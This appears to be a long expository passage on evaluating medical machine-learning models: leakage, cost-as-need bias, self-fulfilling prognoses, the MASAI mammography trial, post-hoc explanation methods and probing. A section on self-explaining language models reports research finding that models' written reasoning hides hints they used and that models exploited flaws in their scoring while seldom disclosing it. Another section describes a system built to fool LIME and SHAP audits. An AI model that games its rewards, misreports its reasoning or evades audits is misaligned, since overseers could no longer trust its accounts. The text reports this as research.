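Under the clinical definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts them to do both can help produce the case it predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think the effect was small, since recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new version was introduced. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

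### Predicting cost instead of need

A model can also predict the wrong target well. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and other support to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used example, which predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Health systems treated this prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was.

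Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

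The developers had trained the software to predict cost, so predicting cost was not a shortcut it had learned. Testing it against costs at other hospitals, or separately for each racial group, could have confirmed that it predicted costs well. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness taken from medical records.

Even a perfect forecast of illness would not quite show the health systems who would benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that this is a causal question. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, but some of them may be too ill for extra nursing to help much, while a moderately ill patient who keeps missing medication might benefit a lot.

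### Data leakage

Sometimes the reported accuracy is itself wrong. Data leakage inflates a model's test score with information that would not be available in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found this error in published research. They counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by May 2024 their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

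They sort the errors into three groups. In the first, researchers fail to keep training and test data apart, for instance by letting scans of the same patient appear in both. In the second, the model has an input it should not have, such as a record of blood-pressure tablets when the task is to detect high blood pressure. In the third, the test cases differ from those the researchers make claims about.

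The first kind of error can be hard to spot. Suppose researchers have 100 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 predictors that are just coin tosses. Most will match the diagnosis in about 50 patients, but by luck the best will match in about 69. If the researchers use all 100 patients to choose that predictor and only then set 20 aside as a test, it will seem to be right about 69% of the time, though on new patients it would be right 50% of the time.

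Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four prominent papers that had claimed complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset filled in this way, and the fourth had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in any of the four. The reported advantage was therefore not evidence that complex models capture something about the causes of war.

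The total of 648 papers depends on which fields have looked for leakage, so it does not measure how common leakage is. Reviewers found errors in 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal decisions, but in only 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a later update on the survey, suggests that the total is a vast underestimate and that medical fields dominate the list partly because they check their published work more carefully.

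Leakage is a flaw in the test, whereas a shortcut can help a model score well even on a properly run test with held-out data. The first Epic model falls between the two. Antibiotic orders were already in the record when it made its late predictions, so they did not come from the future, but by then the predictions were of little use. Deployment exposes the simpler kinds of leakage, because a model forecasting next week's patients cannot have their outcomes in its data.

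### Forecasts that change the outcome

Checking forecasts against later outcomes works well for the weather because forecasts do not change it. In a hospital, a forecast may lead doctors to treat a patient differently. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients by changing their treatment and still look accurate afterwards.

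Their example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital that has always given it to everyone decides to reserve it for the patients who a model predicts will live longest. The model uses the tumour's growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps most.

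Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 patients of each kind and that the hospital now treats only those whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%.

| Tumour | Patients | Survivors the model predicts | Survivors when all received radiotherapy | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

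With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of those who died who had fast-growing ones. Before the change it was

(60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60,

and afterwards it is

(60/80 + 80/120) / 2 = 0.71.

The model appears to have improved after twenty more patients die. It now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has widened the difference between them.

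The model predicted that 40 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 did, so checking its calibration would reveal that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat everyone as they did before, or the treatment they changed has no effect. Good calibration in both periods is therefore a sign that the model has not helped anyone, even though it sounds like the ideal result.

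The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data, but in this example retraining would hide the harm. The retrained model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy from those patients, and 20% would survive, so the predictions would be perfectly calibrated. The average squared error would also fall from 0.24 in the original data to 0.20, because an outcome with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 40% chance.

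Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of such effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if using it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. Write D(M) for the cases that arise when people act on model M. The model is "performatively stable" if

no other model has a lower expected error than M on D(M).

Retraining then gives the same model. The retrained radiotherapy model is stable in this sense, but this only means that its predictions fit the outcomes its use has produced. Patients may still be worse off than they were before the model was used.

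A model's AUC can also fall because the model helped patients. Suppose a model divides 200 untreated people into a high-risk half, of whom 30 would have heart attacks, and a low-risk half, of whom 10 would. Doctors give the high-risk half a drug that cuts their heart attacks to 15. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that chose models by AUC would drop this one and keep the radiotherapy model.

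van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUC like the one Wong, Otles and colleagues found for the Epic model could partly reflect such a benefit. It could equally reflect a poor model, and the AUC does not distinguish between the two. The Epic model's weak results before doctors had ordered a blood culture make the second explanation more likely.

Their theorems cover a simple case in which the model uses one feature with two values and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In that case, the earlier policy, the change in AUC and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad are enough to work out whether the model did harm. Most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, so the rule does not apply to them directly. The paper relies on a hypothetical example and simulations, so it does not show how often such harm occurs, but it does point to real practices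 where harm could occur. For instance, doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who are expected to do badly.

A forecast can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes cases where acting on a prediction changes how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, the patient's death fits the prediction whether or not treatment could have helped. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem in deciding who should be treated with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital excludes certain transplant patients because of a model's forecast, and the technique later improves, the hospital will have no treated patients from whom to learn that such patients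 could now survive.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would help, but doctors presumably make such exceptions for patients who look stronger than their scores suggest, so the results would be too optimistic for everyone else. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Because the trial measures patients' outcomes, its result does not depend on whether the predictions come true.

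### The MASAI trial

The largest trial of this general kind concerns breast cancer screening. In MASAI, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

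*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarises earlier analyses, which had shown that the AI procedure cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers is not clearly a benefit, since some of them might never have caused harm. The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), therefore looked at interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. A procedure that missed dangerous tumours would lead to more interval cancers.

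HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93 in groups of about 53,000 women each. The trial, MASAI, met its non-inferiority goal, which was to show that screening with AI was not worse than screening without it by more than a margin set in advance.

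The press release on ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, went further and said that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The two rates do differ by 12%, but that is a difference of only about 11 cancers. A rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI was not much worse on this outcome, but did not show that it was better.

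The evidence of improvement is stronger for sensitivity. Epocrates reports that sensitivity was higher with the AI procedure than in the control group, where it was 73.8%, and that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It also reports that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Together with the reduced workload, these results make a good case for using the procedure in programmes like Sweden's. The case does not depend on knowing what the software detects in a mammogram. Whether proven benefit is enough to justify using an opaque system is a separate question.

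### What a trial leaves open

In Pearl's terms, MASAI answered a question about doing, namely what happens when the software is introduced into a screening programme. Random assignment made the two groups of women alike apart from the screening procedure, so it is reasonable to attribute the differences in detection and workload to the procedure. The trial did not alter the tumours or the images to see how the software would respond, so it is hardly any evidence that the software has captured how breast cancer develops, or even that it relies on the signs a radiologist would use. The women in the trial would have benefited even if the software had relied partly on some unintended feature that goes with cancer in Swedish mammograms.

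The trial also does not show which part of the procedure helped. The radiologists received risk scores and marks on the images, and the software decided how many of them would read each mammogram. They might have found the extra cancers mainly because of the marks, or because they looked harder at images with high scores. Researchers could separate these effects without looking inside the software by randomly assigning women to versions of the procedure with only one of the features.

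The 2026 study showed that the second version of the Epic model is fairly accurate in four health systems, but Wong, Currey and colleagues state that they did not design the study to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths. The model could help patients, because in the cases it caught, it typically alerted staff 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first acted, depending on the health system. But nurses and doctors who receive several false alarms for each true one may start to ignore the alerts, in which case even a very accurate model would not prevent deaths.

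The same study illustrates why a trial's result may not carry over to another place. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, 17% of Michigan patients without sepsis triggered an alert, but only 6% of Emory's did. A trial at Emory might find that the alerts saved lives, yet the same software could fail at Michigan because staff there had nearly three times as many false alarms per patient without sepsis. MASAI's Swedish results have a similar limit. The software would replace a different procedure in programmes where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so the results do not show how many more or fewer cancers those programmes would detect with it.

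## Explanations produced after the prediction

The MASAI trial measured how AI-supported screening affected cancer detection and workload, but not which features of a mammogram the software relied on. Developers often try to answer such questions with post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a prediction that a separate method or the model itself produces after training. These accounts have helped people find shortcuts that models use, but they can also be wrong about the model. In several experiments, they did little to protect doctors from bad advice.

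### How the main methods work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates a complex model with a simple one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
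2. Make thousands of variants by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its predictions.
4. Give more weight to the variants that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum with only a few terms, perhaps ten, to the recorded predictions.

If f is the model and g the weighted sum, the last step looks for the g that minimises the total over all variants of

weight × (f − g)².

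Suppose a model sorts emails by topic, and removing the word "Posting" typically lowers the predicted probability of "atheism" by 0.15. LIME would then give "Posting" a weight of about 0.15. The method identifies which parts of a particular input would change the prediction if removed. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on two kinds of readable model that used at most ten words per document, so they knew which words each model used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

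SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for doing this from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. For example, a hypothetical model predicts a pneumonia patient's risk of death from age and asthma. It predicts 4% for younger patients without asthma, 2% for younger patients with it, 20% for older patients without it and 10% for older patients with it. The four groups are equally common, so the average prediction is 9%. For an older patient with asthma, SHAP divides the one-point difference between the 10% prediction and this average between age and asthma.

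How much each fact changes the estimate depends on which fact comes first. The average prediction among older patients is 15%, so learning the patient's age first raises the estimate by 6 points, and learning about the asthma then lowers it by 5. SHAP averages each fact's effect over the possible orders.

| Order | Contribution of age | Contribution of asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | +6 (from 9 to 15) | −5 (from 15 to 10) |
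| Asthma first | +4 (from 6 to 10) | −3 (from 9 to 6) |
| Average (SHAP value) | +5 | −4 |

For M features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction for cases that share this patient's values on S. With two features, both weights are 1/2, as in the table.

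Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of adding up contributions that has three properties. The contributions must sum to the prediction when added to the average (9 + 5 − 4 = 10). An absent feature must get nothing. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's contribution must not fall. Exact calculation can require a lot of computation, since the 46 variables of the Pittsburgh neural network would form about 70 trillion sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every model, so most software approximates.

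Saliency maps colour an image to show where the model's output is sensitive. The simplest kind computes the gradient, how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. For a model that calculates 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient is (3, 0.5), so the first input would look brighter on the map. For a neural network, the gradient differs from image to image. It can also be nearly zero for a pixel that matters a lot, if the network already gives its answer a probability so close to 1 that a small change to the pixel barely affects it.

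A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. If a hospital used the invented model and sent home everyone whose predicted risk was below 12%, it would keep an older patient without asthma whose predicted risk was 20%. The counterfactual explanation would be that the same patient would have gone home if they had had asthma. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez groups counterfactuals with LIME and SHAP as "local" methods, because they concern one prediction. A "global" method describes the whole model, for instance by fitting a small decision tree to all its predictions.

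### What an attribution is about

The −4 for asthma correctly describes the invented model, but a doctor who read it as a description of the disease would conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. The counterfactual is also correct about the model but absurd as medical advice. The cardiovascular equations would produce a similar counterfactual, because they gave a woman a lower risk once she was no longer recorded as taking blood-pressure pills.

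In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers often confuse checking a model with learning about what it models. Their example is a simple equation fitted to the grades of Portuguese pupils, marked from 0 to 20. For each point a pupil scores above average in Portuguese, the equation predicts 0.77 points more in mathematics. This describes how the two grades are associated, but it doesn't show whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve a pupil's mathematics. Freiesleben and colleagues think that suitable methods can let researchers learn about such associations from an accurate opaque model, but not about causes unless they make further assumptions.

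An explanation can credit different features depending on whether it describes the model or the data. For example, a model might use only age, predicting a 20% risk for people over 65 and 4% for everyone else. If half the patients are over 65, and exactly those patients draw a pension, the average prediction is 12%, and an older patient's prediction is 8 points above it. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, age and pension each get 4 of those points, because someone who learns only that a patient draws a pension can infer that the prediction is 20%. Lundberg and Lee also offer a simplification that treats features as independent, which gives age all 8 points and the pension none.

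The second version describes the model better. But calculating it requires predictions for older people without pensions and younger people with them, and the data contain no such people. A complicated model may behave quite differently on these impossible cases than on real ones.

### Tests of the explanations themselves

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer could exploit these impossible cases. Many of the variants that LIME and SHAP feed to a model look unlike real data, so the developer can train a second model to recognise them and build a system that decides by race when the input looks real and by some harmless feature when it looks artificial. LIME and SHAP then mostly attribute the system's decisions to the harmless feature. Honest developers don't build such systems, so the result is little evidence of how often explanations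 mislead in ordinary use. But an auditor cannot clear a model based on a LIME or SHAP report alone.

A more basic problem is that some saliency maps are insensitive to what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map must depend on what the model has learned to be useful for finding faults. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all together or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also retrained networks on the same images with shuffled labels, so that there was nothing sensible to learn. A good method should produce clearly different maps after either change. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to the model's weights and its training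 data. A doctor might find such a map convincing because it outlines the organ neatly, even though a network that had learned nothing would have produced a similar outline.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), disputes how much the failure proves, reporting that the result depends on the images. The researchers put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they knew which object each map should highlight. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. In a photograph with a single object, a trained and a random network might well produce similar maps because there is only one thing to highlight. The criticism is fair, but a method that passes on artificial pictures may still fail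 on X-rays, where nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, 2022) found that popular explanation methods frequently disagreed about which features mattered most and even about whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction. The data scientists interviewed for the paper had no principled way to choose between the methods. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions, as the two versions of SHAP do in the pension example. But a user who doesn't know which question each method answers may pick the explanation that looks most plausible and learn little about the model beyond what they already expected.

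*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues, gives the most general negative result. The result concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and an average or baseline prediction. It is linear if its contributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of its contributions for each model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks.

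Suppose a model predicts risk from blood pressure alone, its average prediction is 10%, and it predicts 15% for a certain patient. Completeness requires the contribution of blood pressure to be +5 percentage points. But at this patient's blood pressure, the model's predictions could be either rising or falling as blood pressure increases, with the same average and the same 15% prediction in both cases. So the +5 does not show whether slightly higher blood pressure would raise the prediction, although most people would take it to mean that.

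Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens with many features too. If the class of models is flexible enough, then in the worst case no rule for reading such contributions lets a user infer how the prediction responds to small changes in a feature any better than by guessing. The theorem assumes that the user has only the contributions to go on. It doesn't apply to plain gradients, which measure the slope directly but aren't complete. It also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is a weighted sum of the features. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent, each contribution is then the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average, so the user can divide by that distance to get the weight.

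Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the input and running the model again, which requires no attribution. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the left-right markers on X-rays. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), by Olivier Létoffé, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, instead tries to repair the scores. It starts from the finding that even exactly calculated SHAP values can mislead about which features matter more, and proposes a new definition that avoids the known examples of this. A better definition makes the scores a more reliable guide to the model, but they still don't describe the disease.

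### Models that are readable from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should use models that people can read directly instead of trying to explain black boxes. She argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong for some cases, and the user can't tell which.

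Rudin's argument is strong against surrogates such as LIME, which replace one function with another, but weaker against narrower claims. For example, the claim that moving a marker raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 can be true even though it describes only a tiny part of what the network does. Páez, who quotes the argument, also allows that a surrogate may be useful if it is "true enough" for its purpose.

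Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. They are about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin expects such cases because, when many different models are equally accurate, there is a fair chance that one of them is simple.

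In the pneumonia data too, the readable rule-based model ranked patients almost as well as the neural network. Comparisons that seem to show a large loss of accuracy from using a readable model can be unfair. In Freiesleben and colleagues' school example, the neural network has a squared error of 8.9 on held-out pupils, compared with 16.0 for the readable equation, but the network uses all the recorded attributes and the equation uses a single grade. A fair comparison would give both the same information. The case for readable models is much weaker for images, sound and protein sequences, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, and nobody has written a short list of rules that finds tumours as well as a network does.

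A model that is too simple can also mislead. If it has the wrong form, its coefficients are wrong, even though they are easy to read. Freiesleben and colleagues cite a medical example in which Leo Breiman drew more correct conclusions from analysing a complex model after training than from a standard readable one.

A readable model can still contain a non-causal pattern, as the Pittsburgh logistic regression did with asthma. Rudin's rules may contain one too, because they predict arrests, which depend partly on whom the police watch.

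### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which look easier to judge than weights or coloured patches. Researchers test these reasons by changing something in the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In one such test, reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A) on new questions. Across all the biases tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

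Newer "reasoning" models write out their working at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models on questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, models learned to exploit deliberate flaws in the scoring of their answers. They did so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

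These figures describe models from early 2025, on questions where a model could use the hint without any written working. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested hints that were harder to use. When the models had to work through a complicated clue to benefit from it, their written reasoning nearly always showed that they were doing so. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model could not have reached the answer without it. It is poor evidence for quick judgements, and a model may even describe the addition method taught in schools when its internal calculation used a different one. If a model could make a diagnosis without written reasoning, a fluent paragraph of medical reasoning is hardly any evidence of what produced the answer.

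### Do explanations help people catch a bad model?

An imperfect explanation might still help a doctor notice that something is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap laid over the X-ray.

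The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The model's heatmap highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs, which was a clear clue to the bias.

| Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
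|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased models, and that recovery could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have provided a useful benefit, but they did not restore all the lost accuracy.

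Heatmaps may also add little when the model is good. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with its prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the map. The last increase was not statistically significant and might be due to practice, since the conditions came one after another. The reviewers rated only eight studies, less than a sixth of those they assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

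More favourable results often come from experiments with good advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a benefit for doctors who were not radiologists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct, so an explanation that made people agree with anything would have done equally well.

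Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, compared right and wrong advice directly. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each and asked them to choose among five drugs, before and after advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. Some students saw only the recommendation, and others also got a paragraph of medical reasoning. When the advice was right, the reasoning raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, the reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.9. The average effect was

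0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3 points,

so the explanations helped overall. But they helped by making the students follow the advice more closely, which a more forceful recommendation could also have done, and they gave little protection against errors. Showing probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, made things worse. With that format, explanations of wrong advice cost 6.6 points, against 3.1 without it.

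Students who saw explanations trusted the model somewhat more when it was right. They revised their beliefs as if it were right 88% of the time when its prediction was correct, and 79% of the time when its prediction was wrong. Some of that difference probably came from what they already knew about the drugs. Knowledge seems to help more with experience. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than medical students. An expert can check an explanation against what they know, but a beginner may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Khanna and colleagues found that their more competent but less confident students lost the most from explained errors, 12.4 points. This doesn't contradict the Columbia result, because all of them were still students, and those who would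 have chosen correctly by themselves had the most to lose.

Doctors might also discover a bad model without any explanation, by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians across two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had labelled half of them as high and half as low in sensitivity to a new drug. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. In both experiments, the labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

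| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2, drug useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, drug useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients labelled highly sensitive, of whom about 19 recovered, and 17 labelled low-sensitivity, of whom about 12 recovered. The recovery rates were the same, yet the ratings differed by 18.5 points. With so few patients, any one physician could have seen a difference in recovery by chance, but such differences would have favoured each group about equally often, so they can't explain the average gap in ratings. In the second experiment, the physicians left about 19 patients in the low-sensitivity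 group untreated, and about 13 of those patients recovered anyway. That was a good reason to doubt the drug, but on average the physicians still rated it close to "moderately effective" for this group.

Vinas and colleagues point out that deferring to the labels was partly reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, nobody had told them that the system was experimental, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications. These reasons justify their early decisions better than their final ratings, which came after 60 outcomes. The experiments involved no explanations, so they are evidence about how doctors learn from results, not about the effects of LIME or heatmaps. They do weaken the hope that doctors will notice a faulty model during ordinary work. Somebody has to count outcomes systematically, and the counts are informative only if some treatment decisions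 go against the model's advice.

### Finding faults and forming hypotheses

Explanations have a better record when the user's task is to examine the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right for 94.0% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", part of the message header, which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored only 88.6% on held-out posts. But on web pages about the two subjects from elsewhere, the second classifier scored 69.0% and the first 57.3%. Someone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the first classifier. Most of the people the researchers recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, picked the second after reading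 explanations of a few posts.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no control group, so some of the change could have come from thinking about the same pictures twice, though probably not most of it.

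These students probably noticed the snow because they knew that classifiers take shortcuts and the researchers had asked them how this one worked. Jabbour's clinicians, who missed the bones, had a patient to diagnose, and many may not have known what a heatmap meant. Explanations are therefore probably more useful to a developer or auditor, who has time to look at many cases and follow up a suspicion, than to a doctor who sees one case at a time. The follow-up matters because LIME only suggested that header words were responsible, and the test on new web pages confirmed that the classifier did not generalise.

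Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that explanations produced after a prediction can help researchers understand the world, provided that researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them. In one of their examples, from particle physics, researchers suspected that a network had learned certain physical quantities without being given them. Adding those quantities to the training data hardly improved the network's performance, but removing the information about them made it collapse. These results are good evidence that the network was using that information, although they do not show how.

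Boge and Mosig compare an unexplained success with the early treatment of scurvy. James Lind, a British naval surgeon, showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and from 1797 the navy gave sailors a daily ration. The remedy then failed repeatedly for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain the failures until chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s. An attribution that picks out the right feature puts a researcher in roughly the same position as the navy after Lind's discovery. The researcher knows which feature to investigate, but still has to run experiments on the disease itself to learn what that feature does.

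## Evidence from inside the model

LIME and SHAP relate a model's output to its input without examining the computation in between. Mechanistic interpretability studies that computation through the network's weights and activations, and it can reveal differences between equally accurate networks. Reading information off the activations gives fairly weak evidence of how the network produced an output. Changing the activations and watching the output gives stronger evidence, and checking every step of a proposed algorithm this way gives the strongest.

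### What a probe can show

A successful probe, like those used on Othello-GPT and the orbit networks, shows that the activations contain certain information. The network may not use that information, and may not even have computed it.

In a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, an early layer might just hold a and b side by side. A linear probe with weights 1 and 1 would read a + b perfectly from that layer, although the network has not added anything yet. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina" (*Probing artificial neural networks*, 2021). With a powerful enough decoder, a scientist could identify objects from retinal activity, even though the retina does not recognise them.

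Another worry, which also arose over Othello-GPT, is that the probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but also gets 90% on random labels, its success may owe more to memorising than to anything in the network. Even a linear probe can find features the model doesn't use, as the one on the adding network did, though many researchers assume that only complex probes carry this risk, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method.

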